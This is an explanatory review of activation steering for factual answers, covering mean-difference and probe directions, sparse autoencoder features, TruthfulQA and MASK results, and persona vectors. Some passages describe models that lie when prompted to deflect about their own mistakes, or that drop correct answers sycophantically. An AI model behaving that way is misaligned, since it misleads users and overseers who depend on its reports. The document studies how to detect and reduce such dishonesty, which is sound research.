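# Sparse autoencoder features and mean-difference directions for steering language models toward factual answers

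## Activation steering and what counts as a more factual answer

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without changing its trained weights. Usually, the edit adds one vector to the model's internal state repeatedly as the model generates its answer. Researchers have used steering to shift political slant and the refusal of harmful requests. They have also tried to make answers more factual, using vectors from either of two sources. One is the difference between the model's average internal state on true text and its average state on false text. The other is a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that breaks internal states into a large dictionary of components, some of which track errors or uncertainty.

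Steering might make answers more factual because a model's internal state can hold information that its answers do not reflect. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained simple classifiers on the internal state of LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, and compared them with the model's own answers on a test of common misconceptions. The classifiers were about 40 percentage points more accurate. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, since judging a finished answer is easier than writing one, and random guessing gets half the judgements right. Still, the result suggests finding the direction in which true and false differ and shifting the model's internal state along it.

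### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the final vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, the software picks a token and appends it to the text, and the process repeats. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer.

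The layers share a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer takes its input from the stream through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. At any depth, the stream is therefore the sum of the token's original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays there for the later layers unless one of them subtracts it. Steering is possible because a vector added from outside enters the later layers the same way another layer's output does.

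### The edit and its three choices

The general steering equation is

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. The edit, as *VIAS* (2026) sets it out, happens at every step of generation and needs no change to the weights. Anyone who uses it has to choose v, the layer and α.

The two methods choose the vector differently, but both must also choose a layer, and theory offers little help with that. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that steering tends to work best in the middle of the network. One study they cover tested six behaviours, including hallucination and truthfulness, and found the 15th of 28 layers most effective. However, the mathematical results on why useful directions should exist concern the last layer, and nobody has yet explained the mismatch.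 Some methods edit part of a layer instead of the whole stream. Li and colleagues shifted the outputs of selected attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each head's output reaches the stream through a linear map, so the immediate effect is still to add a fixed vector to the stream.

Papers measure steering strength in different units. Li and colleagues measure the strength, α, in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) scales the vector to 3% of the residual stream's typical norm, then multiplies it by a factor between 0.5 and 2. A strength of 2 in one paper is therefore not directly comparable to a strength of 2 in the other. An edit can be too weak to have any effect or so strong that it damages the text. *Instruction Following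 by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues, 2025) tests five ways of editing hidden states and describes a collapse in fluency.

If we ignore normalisation, adding a fixed vector αv to the state h at the very end of the network favours the same tokens in every context, so it cannot pick out the right answer to each question. The logit of a token y is the dot product of h with an output vector u_y. The edit therefore changes the gap between the logits of two tokens y and w by α(u_y − u_w)·v, which does not depend on the question. If steering at an earlier layer does better, that is because the later layers respond differently to the altered state in different contexts. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the general point that the effect of a fixed vector depends on the current state and on the computation that follows.

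### Linear representation and superposition

Steering with either kind of vector relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a property of the text corresponds to a direction among the activations, and that the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) write the activation as a sum, x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …, where each x is the strength of one feature and each W is its direction. Adding αv would then strengthen one property and leave the rest of the sum unchanged.

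Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong claim, that all features are directions, from a weak claim, that some are. The strong claim is false. For example, researchers have found that models represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak claim is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can exclude any failed case from the "some". The survey also cites a finding that linear structure depends on how often facts occur in training data. In two models, the relation between a country and its capital was linear, but the relation between a company and its chief executive was not. Steering may therefore be less reliable for rare facts, which models are most likely to get wrong, although a general direction for truth might exist even where a particular relation has no direction.

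Lee and colleagues distinguish between whether a classifier can recover a property from an activation and whether the rest of the network uses that property to produce its output. Only an intervention can test whether the network uses it.

Under the second hypothesis, superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions can contain only n perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. One of the small networks that Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained had two dimensions for five features. When each feature occurred rarely enough, the network represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

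Superposition makes feature directions overlap, so steering along one can also change others. If two feature directions of length one have a cosine of 0.1 between them, adding α times the first also raises the reading along the second by 0.1α, and a large model may have thousands of features that overlap with the first in this way. In *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025) therefore expect that an edit aimed at one concept may disturb others and reduce coherence, and that several edits at once may amplify or cancel one another. Superposition is also the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, whose large dictionaries are meant to separate overlapping features.

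### Four targets that go under one name

If a vector changes how a model answers factual questions, it can still be unclear what has changed, because papers use "truthfulness" and "hallucination" to mean at least four different things.

The simplest sense of "factual" is that a statement is true. "Water boils at 100°C at sea level" is true regardless of who writes it or why. Even this sense has two standards. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) requires literal truth about the real world. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes models as encoding a weaker standard, consistency with the majority of examples in the training data. A popular misconception can meet this weaker standard and still be literally false.

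Steering can also target a model's confidence. Kumaran and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 3 27B multiple-choice questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, with an option to abstain. They built a steering vector from 25 answers the model gave with high confidence and 25 it gave with low confidence. All 50 answers were correct, so the vector was not based on a contrast between right and wrong answers. Adding it still made the model abstain less often.

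A model may also produce a falsehood because of its situation, and researchers call this lying when the model gives the true answer under other conditions. *Representations in Motion* (2026) tested a model on statements such as "A group of lions is called a pride", with instructions either to be honest or to lie. The activations in the two conditions separated from about the ninth layer, even though the fact about lions was the same in both.

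A more factual answer can also mean one that is more faithful to a supplied document. If the document contains a mistake, an answer that repeats it is faithful but false. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses eight datasets. One of them, HaluEval QA, gives the model a passage and two answers, only one of which the passage supports. In the same study, the model answered science questions from another dataset, SciQ, without a passage, so it could rely only on its weights.

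An edit could improve one of these without changing another. An edit that discourages lying cannot supply a name the model never learned. Lowering the model's confidence may prevent a wrong guess at the Rosenblatt winner, but it does not make the right name more likely. Making the model follow its source document more closely does not help when the prompt includes no document.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on five types of true and false statement in Llama 3.3 70B. The classifiers transferred well from one type to another but failed almost completely on sycophantic lying, where the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A classifier trained on every type at once did well on all of them, so a shared direction exists. But when they steered a smaller Llama model on factual questions, the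 shared direction slightly weakened the model's preference for correct answers, while most domain-specific directions strengthened it.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports that the same steering code that changed whether a model refused requests did not correct its wrong medical answers. The paper attributes this to a refusal depending on the first token, whereas a correct answer needs sound reasoning over many tokens. Whether or not this explanation is right, the result means that success in steering a model's behaviour is poor evidence that steering can make its answers more factual.

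### The measures

Most work on truthful steering reports results on TruthfulQA. Lin and colleagues wrote its 817 questions to elicit what they call imitative falsehoods, false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. For example, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The test has a multiple-choice form, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, and a form in which the model writes its own. It covers misconceptions, which are only one source of error, so a model that improves on it may not improve on questions about obscure dates or names.

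TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replies "No comment" to all 817 questions gets a perfect score for truthfulness. The benchmark therefore scores informativeness separately, and steering papers often multiply the two rates. This product can overstate the share of answers that are both truthful and informative, because evasive answers raise the first rate while lowering the second. The best model in the original study gave truthful answers 58% of the time and informative ones 63% of the time, which multiply to about 37%, but only 21% of its answers were both. Scores are also hard to compare across papers because the judges are language models, and different papers use different ones. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used two fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, while earlier work used GPT-3.

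Accuracy is a simpler measure, the share of factual questions that the model answers correctly. SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short, difficult questions, is often used to test it.

Accuracy registers only changes that cross the line between wrong and right. To see smaller ones, researchers measure the margin,

m = z_correct − z_wrong

where z_correct is the logit of the correct answer and z_wrong that of the strongest wrong one. A positive margin means that the model prefers the correct answer. An edit that moves m from −3 to −1 has had a real effect, and the answer is still wrong. Averages can mislead for the same reason. Ying and colleagues, who used a similar margin between the correct answer and one distractor, found the largest shifts where the model already favoured the correct answer, and almost none where it favoured the wrong one.

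AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector separates wrong answers from right ones. It is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1, while a value well below 0.5 means the detector ranks the cases backwards. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so a detector can have a high AUROC even if the probabilities it reports are badly inflated. The calculation also doesn't involve editing the model's activations, so a high AUROC doesn't show that steering with the detected signal would change any answer.

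### Corrected, broken and withheld

Accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Nourbakhsh and colleagues edited selected sparse autoencoder features, one at a time, over the text of the answer options in two small Gemma models. Across 20,170 edits, 19 wrong answers became right, 19 right answers became wrong, and 23 wrong answers changed to other wrong answers, so overall accuracy did not change. Reporting only the 19 corrections would make the method appear to work, though rarely, while reporting only the net change would make the edits appear to have no effect.

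Withheld answers are harder to score because the measures treat them differently. On TruthfulQA, replacing a wrong answer with "I don't know" raises the truth rate, and replacing a right one doesn't lower it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDEEA*, warn that a model can inflate its truth rate this way, so they use the product of truth and informativeness as their main score.

In the confidence experiment on Gemma, by contrast, boosting confidence made the model abstain less. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model abstains on 60 of 100 questions and gets 24 of the other 40 right. After steering, it abstains on only 10 and gets 50 of the other 90 right. Correct answers rise from 24 to 50, and wrong answers from 16 to 40. Someone who wants as many correct answers as possible would call this a large gain, but a doctor who acts on each answer would act on two and a half times as many wrong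 ones.

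## How a truth direction is computed from labelled examples, and what adding it does

To compute a truth direction, researchers start with text they know to be true or false. Marks and Tegmark (2023) wrote many of the statements in *The Geometry of Truth* from templates. One template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", gave a true and a false statement for each city on a list. They drew the false country at random, in proportion to how often each country appeared in the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been true more often than statements ending in "Peru", and the resulting vector would have partly represented the word "China".

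Marks and Tegmark also had to choose which token and layer to record the activation from. They gave LLaMA-2, a family of open models from Meta, a prompt that ended with the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They replaced the activations, one position and layer at a time, with those from a prompt that was identical except that it said "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". In the 13-billion-parameter model, the answer depended on the activations over the city's name, over the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The activations over the full stop seemed to hold a summary of the whole statement, so they used those, at layer 15.

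### The formulas

Given one activation x for each statement, the mean-difference direction is

δ = μ₊ − μ₋

where μ₊ is the average activation over the true statements and μ₋ the average over the false ones. This takes no training. Pairing the statements doesn't change the arithmetic, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two averages. The benefit of pairing is balance: Chicago appears once in each class, so whatever the model computes about Chicago alone cancels out.

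A probe direction comes from a classifier. The usual choice is logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a statement is true as

P(true | x) = σ(w·x + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

−Σ [y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P)]

where y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The vector w is then the direction to add. As Li and colleagues point out, adding it amounts to one gradient step towards a higher probability of "true". However, this is the classifier's probability, and the classifier isn't part of the language model. There are other ways to fit a linear classifier. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), for example, includes a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes.

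Guardieiro and colleagues tested two further variants that use principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One takes the first principal component of the activations on positive examples alone, so it may reflect something other than truth, such as topic. The other takes the first principal component of the differences between paired activations. Subtracting the average of those differences first, as standard principal component analysis does, removes the mean difference and leaves only the variation around it. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which end means "true".

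### A two-dimensional example

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, x₁ and x₂. Activations for true statements average (1, 0.5) and those for false statements average (−1, −0.5), so the mean difference is δ = (2, 1). Within each class, x₁ has a variance of 4, x₂ has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, so the covariance matrix is Σ = diag(4, 0.25).

The gap between the classes is wider along x₁, but x₁ is also much noisier. Measured in standard deviations, the classes are one apart on x₁ and two apart on x₂, so a good classifier should rely mainly on x₂. Linear discriminant analysis, a classical method for separating two groups, does this by dividing each gap by the variance:

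w = Σ⁻¹δ = (2/4, 1/0.25) = (0.5, 4)

Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds the same direction, given unlimited data and two normally distributed classes with equal covariance. The cosine of the angle between w and δ is

(2 × 0.5 + 1 × 4) / (√5 × √16.25) ≈ 0.555

which is an angle of about 56 degrees. If the data are normally distributed, classifying along w gets 87% of statements right, and classifying along δ only 73%. As a detector, w is clearly better.

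The classifier's direction may be a much worse edit than the mean difference. Suppose we scale each edit so that it raises the score w·x of the average false statement to that of the average true one. The mean-difference edit is δ itself, which moves the average false statement from (−1, −0.5) exactly to the true average, (1, 0.5). The classifier's edit is (0.15, 1.23), which moves the same point to (−0.85, 0.73) and hardly changes x₁. If the model's later layers compute the output from x₁, the classifier's edit covers 8% of the distance between the classes, while the mean difference covers all of it. If they use x₂ instead, the classifier's edit covers 123%.

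### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers ran into this problem before language-model researchers did. They train linear classifiers to tell from a scan what a person is doing, and may then read the weights as a map of the brain areas involved. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) discusses when such readings are justified. A classifier's weights are a filter, which is a way of extracting a signal from noisy measurements. The paper gives the example of a surgeon who needs to know where a function originates in order to decide where to remove tissue. The surgeon needs the pattern, which is how the signal shows up in each measurement.

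The direction that best predicts a quantity can differ completely from the direction that changes it. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example with two measurements. The first is the quantity of interest minus some noise, and the second is that noise alone. Adding them predicts the quantity perfectly, so the best predictor weights them equally, although the second is unrelated to the quantity. Someone who used these weights to decide what to change would put half the effort into changing noise.

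*Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* gives the formula for converting a filter into a pattern as A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹, where W holds the weights, Σₓ is the covariance of the measurements and Σₛ is the covariance of the target. With a single target, Σₛ only sets the scale, so the pattern is the covariance matrix times the weights. In the two-dimensional example this gives (4 × 0.5, 0.25 × 4) = (2, 1), which is the mean difference again. Adding δ therefore changes each coordinate in proportion to how much true and false statements differ on it.

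### A worst-case guarantee

If we knew exactly how the model reads truth from its activations, it would be best to add the direction it reads along, rather than the pattern. When we don't know this, the mean difference is the best choice, as Nora Belrose proved on the blog of EleutherAI, a non-profit research group.

The proof assumes that the model has its own notion of truth, which it reads from the activation x as β·x + α, where β is unknown. This notion may differ from the labels, which may contain human errors, and the only requirement is that the readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess does. This implies that β·δ is positive. Otherwise, the readout would on average score statements labelled true no higher than those labelled false, and with the usual loss functions such a readout can't predict the labels better than a constant guess.

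We can split β into a part along δ, which must point the same way as δ, and a part at right angles to δ, about which we know nothing. An edit along δ raises the model's truth reading for every possible β, but any other edit lowers it for some possible β. In the example, suppose the model's truth reading is x₁ − x₂, which meets the requirement after suitable scaling. Adding the mean difference raises the reading by 1, but adding the classifier's edit lowers it by about 1.1, even though that edit succeeds by the classifier's own measure.

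The theorem guarantees that the edit shifts the model's reading in the intended direction, but not that the shift is large enough to be useful or that the edit changes nothing else. Editing along δ protects against the worst case, but it isn't always the most effective choice. If the model happened to read truth along w, an edit along w would be 1.8 times as effective as one of the same length along δ.

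### When the labels track something else

Now suppose that the numbers stay the same, but x₁ stands for truth and x₂ for the length of the answer. The true answers in the dataset happen to be longer, perhaps because their writers added qualifications. The mean difference is still (2, 1), but it now has a truth part, (2, 0), and a length part, (0, 1), so adding it to make a model more truthful also pushes the model towards longer answers. Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't remove the length part, because their mean difference would also be close to (2, 1). Researchers can't tell the two parts apart from the vector alone, although they can try to decompose it into sparse autoencoder features.

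Training a probe makes the problem worse here, because length is less noisy than truth and the probe therefore weights it eight times as heavily. The worst-case theorem doesn't help either, since it allows the model's concept to be something merely correlated with the labels. If the model's readout tracks length, the theorem guarantees that the edit will change length.

A researcher can fix this by choosing true and false answers with the same average length. The mean difference then becomes (2, 0), the discriminant direction becomes (0.5, 0), and both point along truth alone. Another fix is to add examples in which the confound has the opposite correlation with truth, as Marks and Tegmark did with negated statements. For statements like "The city of Paris is in France", truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the log probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigned to the text. With "not"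 inserted, the correlation became −0.63, because the model still gives "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". If the plain statements give a mean difference of (2, 1) and the negated ones give (2, −1), the two sets together give (2, 0).

This only works for confounds that someone has thought of. Guardieiro and colleagues, for instance, computed their vector for trivia questions from questions the model had answered correctly and different questions it had answered wrongly, so the vector may also contain whatever distinguishes easy questions from hard ones.

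### The first causal comparison

In 2023, Marks and Tegmark tested whether the mean difference is the better edit. They showed LLaMA-2 two statements about the meanings of Spanish words, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by a third statement for the model to label. They added a direction to the activations over the end of the third statement to make the model treat a false statement as true, and subtracted it to make the model treat a true statement as false. Most of the directions came from statements about cities or the sizes of numbers, so the edit had to work on a new subject.

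They measured the effect as a fraction of the natural gap. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. For a false statement, the normalised indirect effect is

(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

where D_true and D_false are the unedited averages for true and false statements. A value of 0 means that the edit did nothing, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did genuinely true ones.

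In the 13-billion-parameter model, the probe direction from the city statements scored 0.13 for turning false into true and 0.19 for the reverse. The mean difference from the same statements scored 0.77 and 0.90, although both directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well. Including the negated city statements raised the mean difference's scores to 0.85 and 0.97, as expected if the negated statements cancel a confound.

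The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model. With the plain city statements, the mean difference scored 0.58 at turning false into true, compared with 0.55 for the probe, and 0.89 at turning true into false, compared with 0.99. Across the four sets of true and false statements, the mean difference always did better at turning false into true, by between 0.03 and 0.20, but it had no consistent advantage at turning true into false.

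Part of the gap in the smaller model may arise because the edits differed in length as well as direction. Marks and Tegmark made each edit just long enough for its own classifier to score the average false statement the same as the average true one. This makes the length of a probe's edit equal to the length of the mean difference times the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so the probe's edit is never longer than the mean difference and is usually shorter. In the two-dimensional example, the probe's edit has length 1.24 and the mean difference has length 2.24.

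Two of the results are hard to explain in terms of truth alone. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the mean difference still scored 0.70 and 0.54 when it was computed from a dataset with no factual claims, only text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 on the Spanish statements, so the test can't cleanly separate the two. In the second result, adding numerical "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements made the classifiers more accurate on the Spanish statements but cut the effect of the mean-difference edit from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this.

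In this experiment, the model correctly labelled a statement false, then labelled it true after researchers added the truth direction. That counted as a success, though a user would want the correct label. The change is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it judges a statement, but it doesn't show that adding the direction while the model writes would lead it to write something true.

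### Inference-Time Intervention

Li and colleagues had tried that earlier in 2023. Their method, Inference-Time Intervention, starts with 5,918 labelled question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA, which has several true and false answers for each question. They ran LLaMA 7B on every pair, recorded each attention head's output at the last token, and trained a separate probe for each head to tell true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best, for a head in the 14th layer, classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly.

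They then selected the K heads with the most accurate probes and changed the output x of each one to

x′ = x + ασθ

where θ is the truth direction for that head, σ the standard deviation of its activations along θ, and α the steering strength. After trying a range of values, they settled on 48 heads and a strength of 15. Choosing the heads mattered. Editing all of them gave a best score of 35.4% on the product of truthfulness and informativeness, against 42.3% for the selected heads.

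They also compared directions but, unlike Marks and Tegmark, searched for the strength that gave each one its best score, so the difference in lengths can't explain the differences in score. LLaMA 7B scored 30.5% without steering, 31.2% with a random direction, 34.8% with the probe direction and 42.3% with the mean difference. The mean difference also changed the model's predictions on ordinary web text more than the probe did, with a divergence of 0.27 compared with 0.06.

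The gains were larger in instruction-tuned models. The product of truthfulness and informativeness rose from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca and from 51.5% to 74.0% for Vicuna, both instruction-tuned versions of LLaMA 7B. Vicuna's truthfulness rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its informativeness, calculated by dividing the product by truthfulness, fell from about 93% to 84%, so some of the extra truthful answers told the user little. At high steering strengths, the model replied "I have no comment" more often.

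Multiple-choice accuracy rose much less, from 27.8% to 31.9% for Alpaca and from 33.3% to 38.9% for Vicuna. Because the answer choices are fixed, a model can't improve its score by becoming more cautious. The contrast suggests that much of the gain in written answers came from changing how the models respond, and less from changing which answer they rank first.

When every method could use only 5% of the questions, putting worked examples in the prompt raised LLaMA 7B to 49.5%, compared with 43.5% for the intervention. Combining the two raised it to 51.4%.

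Li and colleagues tested whether the directions had captured more than the style of TruthfulQA by applying them unchanged to three other tests. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real search queries; from 89.6% to 91.1% on the trivia set TriviaQA; and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, the model only had to give the right answer a higher probability than one plausible falsehood written by GPT-4. This is much easier than recalling the answer, so these results don't show that the edit helps a model to produce facts on its own.

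### Honesty under pressure to lie

More recent work has found large effects from steering with truth-related directions when a model can answer correctly but is under pressure not to. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. The model was honest in 53.6% of cases without steering. Three ways of applying the same direction raised this to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

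The direction came from 50 scenarios in which the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. Each scenario had two system prompts that were identical except for the final instruction, which told the model to report truthfully in one and to deflect in the other. The model answered under each prompt, and the researchers averaged its activations over each answer's tokens. They then fitted a logistic regression to the 100 averages and used its weights as the direction.

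The MASK result comes from a probe direction, but in this model the probe and the mean difference nearly coincide, with a cosine that averaged 0.94 across layers, or an angle of about 20 degrees. In Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba, the cosine averaged 0.80, or 37 degrees. Herbster and colleagues explain that the honest and dishonest activations overlap more in that model, so the direction that separates them better lies further from the mean difference. They suggest that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases. It may be better for detection, but the two-dimensional example shows why it need not be better for editing, and they did not compare the two directions for steering.

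Three ways of applying the direction were tested on MASK. The simplest adds a fixed vector to every token's activation and scored 77.1%. The other two measure how far each activation lies along the direction and change it only if it is on the dishonest side of the classifier's boundary. One moves it to a set point 36 standard deviations of the honest activations past the honest average, and scored 81.2%. The other moves it across the boundary by an amount proportional to how far it was on the wrong side, and scored 75.5%. The gains were largest on questions about known facts and facts supplied in the prompt, and smaller on statistics.

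An earlier attempt by Anthropic researchers cut dishonesty on MASK by 15%, compared with about 60% for the best method here. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference largely to better training data and a careful choice of layer.

In Herbster and colleagues' own test scenarios, the model scored 24 out of 100 for honesty when the system prompt told it to deflect, and 93 with an honest prompt. With the deflecting prompt, adding the fixed vector at all tokens, including those of the prompt, raised the score to 75, while adding it only at the answer's tokens raised it to 38. Most of the effect therefore depends on changing how the model represents its instructions, and the researchers suggest that the edit weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write.

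A false answer still counts as honest on MASK if it matches the model's belief. On MMLU, which tests knowledge, steering with the same direction lowered accuracy. The proportional method lowered it from 82.2% to 78.9%, the fixed vector lowered it by about 13 points, and the set-point method, which had the best honesty score, lowered it to 65.8%. In this model, neutral exam questions often fall on the dishonest side of the boundary, so the method edits their activations even though they need no correction.

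### Steering against a written instruction

Steering has small effects when nobody is pushing the model to lie. Guardieiro and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B on a two-option version of TruthfulQA and on TriviaQA, where the model had to write its own answer. They chose the layer and steering strength using separate validation questions. For comparison, they also told the unsteered model to pick the factually correct option or to give the correct answer.

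| Method | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Written instruction | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Mean difference | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Probe direction | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| First principal component of positive examples | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| First principal component of differences | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The error margins are about 0.09 to 0.10, too wide to tell whether the mean difference works better than the probe, or whether either works better than no steering. The results do make a large benefit from either direction unlikely. On TriviaQA, none of the four vectors improved on the unsteered model. On TruthfulQA, the best vector raised the score by 0.03, while a one-sentence instruction raised it by 0.07. Prompting also outperformed activation edits on AxBench, a benchmark of general steering.

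### A vector for hallucination

A mean difference can also represent a model's habit rather than whether a statement is true. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues computed directions for character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. They compared the model's activations when it displays a trait with those when it doesn't, as The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* explains. The hallucination vector points towards making things up, so reducing fabrication requires subtracting it. Chen and colleagues also use such vectors to monitor a model in use and, according to their summary, to predict and control shifts in its personality.

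The choice of contrast limits how much this vector can improve factual accuracy. If a question is about a person who wasn't in the model's training data, the model has no correct biography to give, so the alternative to an invented one is a response like "I don't know". The two kinds of response then differ largely in whether they attempt an answer. Subtracting the vector may well prevent false answers, but probably more often by making the model decline to answer than by making it answer correctly.

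Adding any large enough vector changes what a model writes, so a vector like this needs a control. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tested vectors for four traits in OLMo 3, an open model, against random directions and against mean differences recomputed after randomly swapping the labels on the examples, all at the same layer and strength. Both controls had almost no effect on the traits, while the real vectors had 3 to 10 times as much. This shows that not just any disturbance of that size would have the same effect, but it doesn't rule out confounds such as length. Shuffling the labels removes a difference in length between the two classes along with the difference in the trait, so a vector that worked mainly through length could pass the same test.

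## How features for error and uncertainty are found in a sparse autoencoder

Training a sparse autoencoder takes no labels and produces thousands of vectors, whereas computing a mean difference uses labelled examples to produce one. Researchers then have to find out which of the autoencoder's vectors, if any, concern truth, error or uncertainty.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few entries of a large dictionary. Its encoder turns an activation x, which has n numbers, into a list f of M feature activations, where M is much larger than n and nearly all the entries are zero. Its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, define the two steps as

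f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where the activation function σ makes every entry positive or zero. Each feature therefore has two vectors. Its row of W_enc measures how active the feature is. Its column of W_dec is the decoder direction d_j, which has length one, and the decoder adds it to the reconstruction in proportion to f_j.

To steer with a feature, researchers usually add αd_j, a multiple of its decoder direction, to the activation. They can also clamp the feature at a chosen value c by adding (c − f_j)d_j, which makes a larger edit the further f_j is from c. In the brain-imaging work's terms, the encoder row is a filter and the decoder direction is closer to a pattern, so the decoder direction is the natural one to add.

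Training minimises the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the reconstruction loss, the squared distance between the activation and its approximation. In the second term, ‖f‖₀ is the number of active features, and λ is the penalty added for each one. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could spread every activation over thousands of features, and there would be little reason to expect any single feature to be interpretable.

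Early sparse autoencoders penalised the sum of the feature activations instead of the number of active features. This makes features come out too weak, a problem that *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) calls shrinkage. Suppose an activation has strength a along a single feature direction, and the autoencoder gives that feature strength f. With the older penalty, weighted by λ, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = a − λ/2. With a fixed penalty of λ per active feature, the loss is a² if the feature is off and λ if it is on at full strength, so it is best to switch the feature on only when a is greater than √λ, and then at full strength.

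The JumpReLU function, which Gemma Scope uses for σ, has this shape:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise

The autoencoder learns a separate threshold θ for each feature. A tiny change in a threshold usually leaves the number of active features unchanged, so the ordinary gradient of that number is zero and can't be used to adjust the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore train the thresholds with an approximate gradient, the straight-through estimator.

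Gemma Scope is a public collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders from Google DeepMind. It covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models and a few layers of the 27-billion-parameter one, with dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the whole Gemma 3 family, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026). Lieberum and colleagues trained each of the original autoencoders on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text like that used to pretrain the first Gemma models. The text isn't labeled true or false, and the autoencoders are trained only to reconstruct activations from a small number of active features, so researchers have to search the trained dictionaries for any feature that tracks error.

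### Five ways to choose a feature

Researchers have several ways to search a dictionary, and only the first works without labels for right and wrong answers.

| Method | What makes a feature score highly | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Text label | Its written description matches the search | A language model to write descriptions |
| Firing frequency | It fires on many more wrong answers than right ones | Labelled examples |
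| AUROC | It is usually more active on a wrong answer than on a right one | Labelled examples |
| Sparse logistic regression | It has a large weight in a classifier that uses few features | Labelled examples |
| Logit attribution | Its decoder direction favours the wrong answer's token over the right one's | A right and a wrong answer to each question |

A language model labels a feature by reading passages where the feature fires and writing a short description. Researchers then test whether the description predicts where the feature fires in other passages. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested each description on 100 passages where the feature fired and 100 where it didn't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62.

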